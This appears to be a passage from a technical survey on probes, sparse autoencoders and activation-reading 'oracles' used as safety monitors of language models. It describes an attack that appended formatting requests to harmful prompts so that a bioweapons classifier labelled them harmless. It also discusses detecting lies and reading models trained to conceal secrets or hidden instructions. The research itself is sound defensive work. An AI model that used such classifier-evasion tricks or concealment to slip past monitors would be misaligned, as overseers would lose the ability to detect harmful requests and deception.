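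One of their extra tests suggests why the features helped. When they max-pooled the encoder's values before the sparsifying step, performance was about the same, so sparsity contributed little to the classifier. Those values are dot products plus a constant, so the gain seems to have come from taking maxima along many useful directions. This is close to MultiMax with a very large number of heads that an SAE has learned without labels.

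If so, SAE classifiers may share MultiMax's tendency to raise false alarms on long texts. We can't tell from the results so far, because Kantamneni and colleagues cut their texts to at most 1,024 tokens and Tillman and Mossing's moderation examples were typically hundreds of tokens long.

Tillman and Mossing also found a strong alternative that needs no SAE. They appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a linear probe on the last token, where the model was about to answer. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than SAE probes and did about as well when labels were plentiful. However, the model has to process the passage again together with the question.

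### Do features carry over to new kinds of text?

Bricken and colleagues had one result in favour of SAEs. When they translated test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, the classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. For this test, biology texts made up 90% of the SAE's training data, so its features were unusually well suited to the task.

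In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, a general-purpose SAE did much worse when the language changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It wasn't active at all on the French phrase. A feature can represent something narrower than its name suggests, even if the name is correct and readable.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse probes would generalise better in detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks added. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The out-of-distribution test used new sources of prompts, new jailbreaks and new harmless transformations.

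An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fit the training data and did almost perfectly on similar texts, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to measure how much information it loses. These probes performed only 0.002 worse than probes on the original activation on familiar data, but 0.048 worse on new data. With the chat-trained SAE, the drop on new data was 0.039. So a reconstruction can seem good enough on familiar texts and still lack information that a probe needs on new ones.

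The team reduced its work on SAEs after this and similar negative results. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that sparse probing isn't really a test of SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not produce a sparse probe that generalises better unless the task depends on only a few concepts. This is a good objection to drawing general conclusions about SAEs, and Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should do better. However, the linear probe's better performance is enough reason to choose it as a classifier.

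The main counterexample is a commercial system described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which uses SAE probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The developers trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, then tested them on real ones. A separate Llama 3.1 8B model supplied the activations.

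On the real messages, SAE probes had higher recall than ordinary or attention probes on raw activations. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probes when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the personal data, and better when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire develops interpretability methods and has an interest in this result, but its experiment also differs from the earlier ones. The probes classify individual tokens, so pooling over a text doesn't matter. Much of the data is in Japanese, and on English data alone the SAE probes didn't beat probes on raw activations. The SAE had only eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Goodfire suggests that larger SAEs may split a concept into narrower features that generalise less well. The best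 SAE probe was a random forest, so the comparison was not between two linear classifiers.

Goodfire reports that the same Llama model had an F1 score of 51% when prompted to find the personal data and 96% with the SAE probe. F1 combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. The gain includes the effect of training on labelled examples, so it doesn't measure how much the SAE contributed.

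### Have newer autoencoders closed the gap?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the original benchmark. Newer designs made slightly better classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new SAE design on Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Their SAE learns to rescale and shift activations before splitting them into features. On the SAEBench benchmark, it did better than both existing SAEs and raw activations when the classifier could use only a few features. On the benchmark from Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains were marginal. They nevertheless write that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections, a stronger conclusion than their results support.

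Synthetic data let researchers check SAEs against features known to be present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in one such test. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), classifiers on the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974. The regression had far more labelled examples than most developers will have, but the test shows that the activations contained enough information for a higher score than the SAE classifiers reached.

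There is less evidence on transcoders, a related method that uses sparse features to reproduce what a component such as an MLP computes from its input. Smith and colleagues predicted that SAE-based techniques, including transcoders, are unlikely to transform interpretability soon.

### Finding faults in a classifier or its data

Readable features have been more useful for debugging. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their bioweapons classifier treated one irrelevant feature as strong evidence of harmlessness. The feature was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, which happened to appear mostly in the harmless training examples.

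They used this to attack the classifier by adding three different endings that activated the feature to each of 300 harmful prompts. One ending, for example, asked for an abstract of at most 150 words. The classifier labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The same endings also worked against the classifier that used raw activations, so the SAE had revealed a fault in the training data that affected both classifiers. Endings chosen by inspecting the raw classifier's largest weights, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", worked far less well.

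Smith and colleagues found a similar problem. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training. The linear probe's excellent results therefore depended partly on a dataset that SAE features had helped to clean.

Simpler methods can find some of the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, which revealed the same cue. The SAE has the advantage of listing many possible cues separately, while a linear probe mixes them into one direction.

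Identifying and removing bad features doesn't always fix a classifier. On three of the tasks where SAE probes generalised poorly, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed. Automatic descriptions of features can also be misleading. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer who deleted features based on their descriptions might have removed the most useful one.

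Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. These results fit that view. A developer who already has labels for harmful requests can usually train a good probe without an SAE, but may not know to look for question marks or italics.

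## How can one tell whether a probe reads the model or has learned the task itself?

Even with clean training data, it can be unclear whether a probe's skill comes from the target model or from the probe's own training. If a target model only copied the words of its input into its activations, a large enough probe could still learn to recognise harmful requests from those words and the training labels. It would also do well on new texts, since it would have learned a general rule. But the target model would represent only the words, and only the probe would recognise harm.

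Real activations also preserve most of the text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The concern that a critic has learned the task itself grows with the critic's size and is greatest for reader models, which already have a language model's knowledge. The table compares the designs for activations of 5,000 numbers.

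| Design | Parameters trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Classifier on 16 SAE features | 17 (plus about 160 million in a 16,000-feature SAE, trained without labels) |
| Linear probe, one layer | 5,001 |
| Attention probe, one head | 10,001 |
| Linear probe, 30 layers joined together | 150,001 |
| Second-degree polynomial probe, 64 directions | about 325,000 |
| Ten-head attention probe with a small network | about 512,000 |
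| Covariance probe, 64 × 64 products | about 644,000 |
| MLP probe, 256 hidden units | about 1.3 million |
| Multi-layer probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues | 46 to 86 million |
| Reader model with all its weights trained | for example, 8 billion |

Even a small linear probe, with 5,001 parameters, can almost always memorise any set of labels for up to 5,001 texts. The number of parameters is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a probe can learn by itself.

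### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how far a probe learns the task itself by giving it a second task that the target model can't have learned. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and use it wherever the word occurs. "Run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. They draw tags in proportion to how often they occur in the real task.

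A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word from its activation and remembering the arbitrary tag. Its accuracy is limited by the share of test words that also occurred in training, apart from lucky guesses. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang used about 40,000 sentences to train probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The results below are for ELMo's first layer. The parameter counts follow from its 1,024-number activations and the 45 tags.

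| Probe | Parameters | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,125 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one layer of 1,000 units | 1.07 million | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two layers of 1,000 units | 2.07 million | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 10,735 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one small layer | 10,745 or 48,195 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

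The large MLPs gain 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on the random one, so a small gain from a non-linear probe is weak evidence that the target model encodes something non-linearly. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, made the one-layer MLP slightly less selective. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and penalties on large weights worked better.

The last row has two parameter counts because the paper gives the size of the small layer as 10 units in one place and 45 in another. In either case, one of the linear probes has almost the same number of parameters, and the MLP beats it on random tags by 17 or 9 points. So a probe's form affects how much it can memorise, even when the number of parameters is about the same.

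Low selectivity shows that a probe could have learned the task itself, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control task, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words, was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, in which case an MLP may be the better choice.

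Control tasks are harder to build for safety monitors. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it again in the test. A conversation usually occurs only once, so a probe could not predict its random label. A developer could give random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic or a system prompt, but the result would depend on what the developer chose to label.

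### Random labels also test the activations

Control accuracy depends on the layer being probed as well as on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same kind of linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its second. Accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.2% to 96.6%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there relies less on memorising them.

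Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this dependence by comparing GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters they had randomized. They used linear probes, MLP probes and a third method, which puts a prefix of learned vectors before the sentence and takes the tag from the model's next-token prediction. This method trains the prefix and leaves the model's weights frozen.

| Method | Target model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
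|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | trained | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Linear probe | reset | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| MLP probe | trained | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| MLP probe | reset | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Trained prefix | trained | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Trained prefix | reset | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

The MLP's accuracy on random tags fell by 24 points when only the target model changed. Training the target model had apparently made words easier to identify from its activations, which helps with any task that depends on word identity.

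The two tests also rank the methods differently. On the trained model, the prefix is the least selective method. On the reset model, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which would be right 12.6% of the time, while both probes still learn a good deal. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns little by itself. But a prefix has to work through all the layers of the target model, and they acknowledge that random layers may prevent it from learning. This possibility weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

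### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can observe the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ can never be lower than it. This gives the bound

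$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Suppose half of all texts are harmful, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about harmfulness. An MLP that reaches 0.2 bits shows that they carry at least 0.8 bits. The MLP gives the better estimate, and limiting its capacity would only make the estimate worse.

The argument then takes a surprising turn. As Gao noted, activations add no information once the full text is known. If no two texts produce exactly the same activations, one can in principle recover the text from them, so they lose none either. Therefore

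$$I(T;R) = I(T;\text{text}).$$

The equation holds for any model that keeps its inputs distinct, even one with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore show how well the property can be predicted from text, but nothing about the particular model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that, on their definition, looking for grammar in activations makes no sense.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) also objects to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The paper prefers to compare the activations with a simpler version of themselves, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word. The gain from context is the difference between the two in mutual information with the property being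 probed.

Selectivity and information gain may differ less in practice than the argument suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) report in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two criteria have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms and lead to very similar choices of probe. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using a randomised control instead of relying on cross-entropy alone.

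Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that a probe can miss information in a model's activations, a limit their theory leaves out. They compared BERT, an early language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Using the best MLPs they could train, they estimated that BERT held more information about part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain from context was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative. The probes had too little data to extract everything that BERT's activations contained. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but its advantage was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

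A probe's result depends on how easy the information is to extract as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues' framework does not measure ease of extraction, but they agree that later work should.

### Measuring how hard the label is to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their example, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, Bob can work out most of them after receiving a few.

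In the online version of this code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

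where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early blocks and so produces a long code.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data, which have 950,028 training labels and 45 tags. Without a probe, encoding each label takes $\log_2 45 = 5.49$ bits, so the full set takes about 5,095 kilobits (a kilobit is 1,024 bits here). The first block contains 0.1% of the labels and takes about 5 kilobits. The table gives the full code length for the two-layer MLP on ELMo's first layer.

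| Labels | Accuracy | Code length | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags | 97.5% | 96 kilobits | 0.10 |
| Random tags | 91.9% | 515 kilobits | 0.56 |

The accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags need more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten sizes and types of MLP trained on these embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but their code was never shorter.

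A second version of the code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they use. On ELMo's first layer, this reduced a probe with 2.07 million weights to about 40,000 for real tags and about 307,000 for random tags. A large probe may not use all its capacity, and the number of weights left shows how much the task required.

Code lengths depend on the type of probe and how it learns, and they grow with the dataset, so they are comparable only for the same labels. A short code shows that this type of probe can learn the property easily from the activations, but not that the target model uses the property or that the property would have been harder to learn from the words alone.

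### Accuracy at each level of complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue against optimising a probe for accuracy or simplicity alone. A developer who wants only accuracy is building an ordinary classifier, which may reveal little about the target model. If only simplicity counts, the best input is often a vector that encodes only the word's identity, because a very simple probe can't use much more than that.

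Their solution is to train many probes and plot the best accuracy at each level of complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can fit its training data after the labels are shuffled. Unlike a control task, this measure doesn't need words that recur, so a developer could also use it for whole conversations. One set of activations is clearly better than another if it allows higher accuracy at every level of complexity.

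A task can only show what a model adds if simple rules can't already solve it. On part-of-speech tagging, these curves showed little advantage for BERT. With linear probes of any complexity, fastText and plain word identities did better than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In English, a dictionary that looks up each word's tag in the training data was right 86% of the time. BERT did much better on full grammatical parsing, which depends on the whole sentence. The area under its curve in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identities.

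Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, disagree that harder tasks are needed, because any task is hard with few examples. They measure how much the activations help a learner who has seen only a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N).$$

Both terms are cross-entropies, the first for guessing from label frequencies and the second for a probe that also uses the activations. If guessing has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per text, a probe trained on ten examples might give high probability to wrong labels and have a cross-entropy of 1.4 bits, so the activations contribute −0.4 bits. With a thousand examples, the probe's cross-entropy might fall to 0.2 bits, and the contribution would be +0.8 bits.

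Under this measure, processing a text can make it more informative to a learner with limited data, which fits experience better than ordinary mutual information does. With very little data on English grammatical relations, probes on the activations of BERT and two related models did worse than guessing from label frequencies, while fastText helped. With unlimited data and a suitable probe, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information and the original objection applies again, so the whole learning curve is more useful than its end point.

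### Does it matter for a monitor?

This debate was about what language models encode, but a monitor only has to give correct verdicts. If a probe catches cyberattack requests at an acceptable false alarm rate, the operator may not care whether the target model or the probe detects the attack. A probe that has learned the task itself still takes little compute to run. On traffic similar to the training data, a more expressive probe that makes fewer mistakes is the better monitor.

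The distinction matters more when the monitor is meant to find something the text doesn't reveal. Suppose a model states a false date for a battle. It may be mistaken, or it may know the right date and be lying. A large critic that has learned many dates would flag the answer in either case, and would do very well on a test in which every false answer was a lie. But it would also flag honest mistakes as lies, and miss lies about facts it hadn't learned. Apart from cost, an operator would also have little reason to choose such a critic over a text filter.

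Even a simple probe can read the wrong property. The linear probes that failed von Klinski and colleagues' tests probably read the target model's representation of obedience instead of truth. Limiting a probe to one direction restricts what it can compute but does not determine which of the available properties it picks up. A selective probe can therefore fail just as badly as a large MLP when the text and the model's internal state diverge.

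A probe that filters ordinary misuse can be judged mainly by its errors on realistic traffic, so a developer can reasonably choose the most accurate one. A probe meant to detect deception or hidden goals needs further tests, because labelled examples of real cases are scarce and accuracy on staged examples can have several explanations.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
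|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text alone | If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of hidden information | If the probe wins, the activations may just be a more convenient form of the text |
| Use an untrained copy of the target model | High accuracy means that the input and the probe explain much of the result | Low accuracy doesn't prove that the trained model represents the property itself |
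| Keep only items that the target model demonstrably knows | False answers in the data are less likely to be honest mistakes | The wording may still give away the label |
| Run the same text through differently trained models | Correct verdicts that differ between models can't come from the text alone | The probe may detect side effects of the training |
| Test on a new kind of text | Success makes cues peculiar to the training data less likely | Both kinds of text may share a misleading cue |
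| Change the activations and observe the behaviour | Whether the target model uses the direction that the probe found | Whether the direction means what its label suggests |

The text-only baseline has to be strong. The dictionary that tags 86% of English words correctly is useful because it shows how little of a probe's accuracy is left to explain. The bag-of-words classifier that McKenzie and colleagues used can detect words that give away the label, but it would miss cues in word order. A fine-tuned language model is a stricter baseline, and the two 2026 studies cited by Oldfield and colleagues found that activations did not consistently outperform text-only predictors.

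Results with untrained models depend on which parts are random. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, the MLP's accuracy on real tags fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. Hewitt and Liang instead kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained recurrent network on top. An MLP then reached 97.1%, compared with 97.0% on ELMo's second trained layer. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, with a different dataset and probe, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one. But the code lengths, which are shorter when the probe learns faster, were 192 and 294 kilobits. An untrained baseline is therefore more informative when the developer also measures how quickly the probe learns.

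Testing only on items the model knows matters most in research on lying. MASK uses neutral questions to find these items, and Tyagi and Heimersheim keep only examples that the target model had judged correctly. Another test would use questions that the model sincerely gets wrong. A probe that follows the model's beliefs should treat these answers as honest, while one that has learned the facts would flag them. Both approaches rely on the model's answers to neutral questions, and a model that consistently hides its knowledge could answer them falsely.

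The most direct test of a probe is to keep the text fixed and change the model. For example, Cooney and colleagues' gender models are lying when they deny knowing the user's gender, but the same words may be honest from the model they were trained from. A probe that reads the model's knowledge should score the two denials differently, while a classifier that sees only the text must give them the same score. The developer would also need a third model, trained for a similar length of time on something harmless, to check that the probe isn't just reacting to the change in weights.

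Belinkov describes a related experiment that he, Ravichander and Hovy ran. They trained target models on data in which a linguistic property always had the same value, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the activations. A property can therefore be recoverable even when it is of no use for the target model's task.

Transfer tests are easy to run, and several have exposed failures. The most useful ones break the link between the label and a suspected cue, as von Klinski and colleagues did by putting true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the target model may represent the property differently in the new setting or may not represent it there.

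Causal intervention comes closest to testing whether the target model uses the property. Probe accuracy can't replace it, because two of Marks and Tegmark's truth directions classified statements about equally well but had very different effects on the model's answers. Belinkov cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the activations from which probes predict a property best are not always the ones that matter when the model is fine-tuned for the same task. But Lovering and colleagues found that a model's predictions are more likely to be consistent with a property when it has a short description length, which is some evidence that description length indicates use.

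Interventions are harder to interpret for non-linear probes, which have no single direction to add or remove. A developer can change an activation step by step to raise an MLP probe's score, but the change may exploit a quirk of the MLP without changing the target model's behaviour. Even with a linear probe, a large change can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it handles real text.

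## How does a language model learn to read another model's activations?

A reader model takes a question in words and is usually a copy of the target model that receives activations in place of part of its input text. The first reader models relied on abilities the model already had. Later ones are trained to read activations, the best-known on about a million examples, and can sometimes uncover facts that the target model conceals.

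### Reading without training

Two methods from early 2024 prompt a model to repeat or summarise a message, with an activation inserted where the message should be.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) prompt LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with five placeholder tokens and a request to summarise the message. As the model processes the prompt, they replace the placeholders' vectors in an early layer with the activation they want to read. The model then writes its answer as usual.

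A language model can continue almost anything fluently, so part of the answer may have nothing to do with the activation. If the activation represents Mount Everest, for example, the reader may add that it is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word $t_i$ of the answer a relevancy score,

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}),$$

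which is its probability with the activation $h$ inserted minus its probability without. "Everest" should score high. "Attraction" should score low, because the words "popular tourist" already make it likely.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized this technique in *Patchscopes*. The developer chooses the prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the activation, the model that reads it, and a function that transforms the activation before it is inserted. For example, the activation of a country's name can replace that of X in the prompt "The capital of X is". When they read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king.

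Both papers compare their readers with linear probes. Chen and colleagues used descriptions of events in text games and asked which of two states an object was in at the end. Depending on the layer, the untrained reader was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested their reader on twelve tasks about facts and common sense. Without any training data, it clearly beat probes on six and did about as well on five. An untrained reader is therefore a reasonable choice when labels are very scarce.

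However, a correct answer doesn't show that the activation contained it. The activation might represent only "France", and even without training, the reader's remaining layers could supply "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information, and claim only that the reader can decode the answer from the activation.

### From LatentQA to activation oracles

Later in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (LatentQA) and Costarelli, Allen and Field (Meta-Models) began training reader models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on their work.

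Nobody has a list of activations with their correct descriptions, so LatentQA gives the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and records activations during the conversation that follows. The reader must then answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose answers follow from the instruction. In some examples, the reader receives activations only from the user's message or the reply, so it must infer the instruction from its effects on those activations.

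Karvonen and colleagues kept this task and added two broader ones. They call the resulting model an activation oracle. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations come from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question. With three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the researchers then add the target model's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$, after rescaling it to the same length:

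$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Suppose $h_i$ is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i$ is $(0,20)$. The rescaled activation is $(0,5)$, and adding it to $h_i$ gives $(3,9)$. An activation of $(0,2)$ would give the same result, so the oracle, like a cosine probe, can't use an activation's length. But rescaling also lets it accept activations from different layers, differences between two activations, and SAE features without separate calibration.

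LatentQA replaces the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their original length during training. Adding a vector of matched length solved the problem.

From there, the oracle works like any other language model. Its attention carries information from the placeholders to the question, and it generates an answer one token at a time. The researchers fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction,

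$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 64$, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Over all the linear layers of Qwen3-8B, it has about 175 million. That is a small share of the model, but still 35,000 times the size of a linear probe on 5,000-number activations. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 trained all the weights.

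### A million training examples

| Training task | Examples | Activations supplied | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | One token or a run of tokens from web pages and chats | Which tokens came just before these? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Usually one token near the end of a text | Is this statement true? |
| Instructions to the target model | 64,000 | All or part of a conversation | What is the assistant's tone? |

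The first task needs no human labels, so its examples are almost unlimited. The oracle never has to predict a token whose activation it receives, because that would be too easy. The second task combines seven existing datasets. For this task, Karvonen and colleagues varied which token position the oracle read, because oracles that always read the same position generalised poorly.

The million examples contain about 65 million tokens. The activations come from points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, 12 for Gemma-2-9B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. A developer trains the reader once per target model and can then ask it any number of questions.

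Adding the datasets one at a time generally improved the results. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and test did best with all three datasets, and the other two were within the margin of error. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on classification and instruction questions. The second, for which 60% of the examples involved predicting nearby text, did better on most tests despite being trained on far fewer labelled questions. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

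The benefit depended on the model. On Gemma and Llama, a reader trained only on instruction questions already came close to the best earlier interpretability methods, but it was less stable. Its accuracy on one task was 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best.

More recent recipes give the reader model more information from the target model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using activations from several layers and positions, injecting them more strongly, and training on text that the target model wrote. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. In a quarter of its training examples, the oracle has to predict the target model's response or next step of reasoning.

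### Secrets, audits and unfamiliar questions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. In the Taboo task, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about its own secret word but never outputs the word. The second task uses Gemma models that assume a user's gender and deny knowing it. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction written in base64, a simple text encoding, and refuses to reveal the instruction.

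The researchers asked the target model for its secret, collected the resulting activations, and asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original models, not from the secret-keeping versions.

The oracle recovered the encoded instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Taboo, it found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. The strongest text-only method starts the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the target model finish it. The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three tasks.

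The Taboo result is more informative, despite the low score. All 20 models receive the same requests but have different secret words, so an oracle can't work out the right word from the text alone. This is a version of the strongest test for a probe, which keeps the text fixed and changes the model. The encoded instruction, however, could be decoded by anyone who has the prompt. That task shows that an oracle can get around the model's refusal to answer, but it doesn't show that the oracle can read information missing from the text.

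The choice of token also had a large effect. On Taboo, the reader trained only on instruction questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole request and 21.6% when given activations from only the token that opens the assistant's turn. The higher score matched the full oracle's main reported score. In a real audit, nobody would know the secret, so they couldn't test which token works best.

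In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the effects of fine-tuning. They trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, mixed half and half with ordinary chats. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An agent built on GPT-5 used ten of these descriptions, and in some runs also conversations with the models, to work out what the fine-tuning had taught.

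With the oracle, the agent scored about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with it. An earlier method for interpreting differences scored the same, but tuning it took about 100 trial runs per task. Both did slightly better than an agent that could only talk to the models. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own subject.

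The oracles also answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets outside their training data, including questions about the language of a sentence and whether a headline was about China. Each test used a single activation near the end of the text. Untrained readers scored close to chance, though Karvonen and colleagues suspect this was partly because of the prompt format. The oracles did well on activations from a third and two thirds of the way through the model, depths they had not been trained on, but much worse on activations from the first tenth of the model.

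### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

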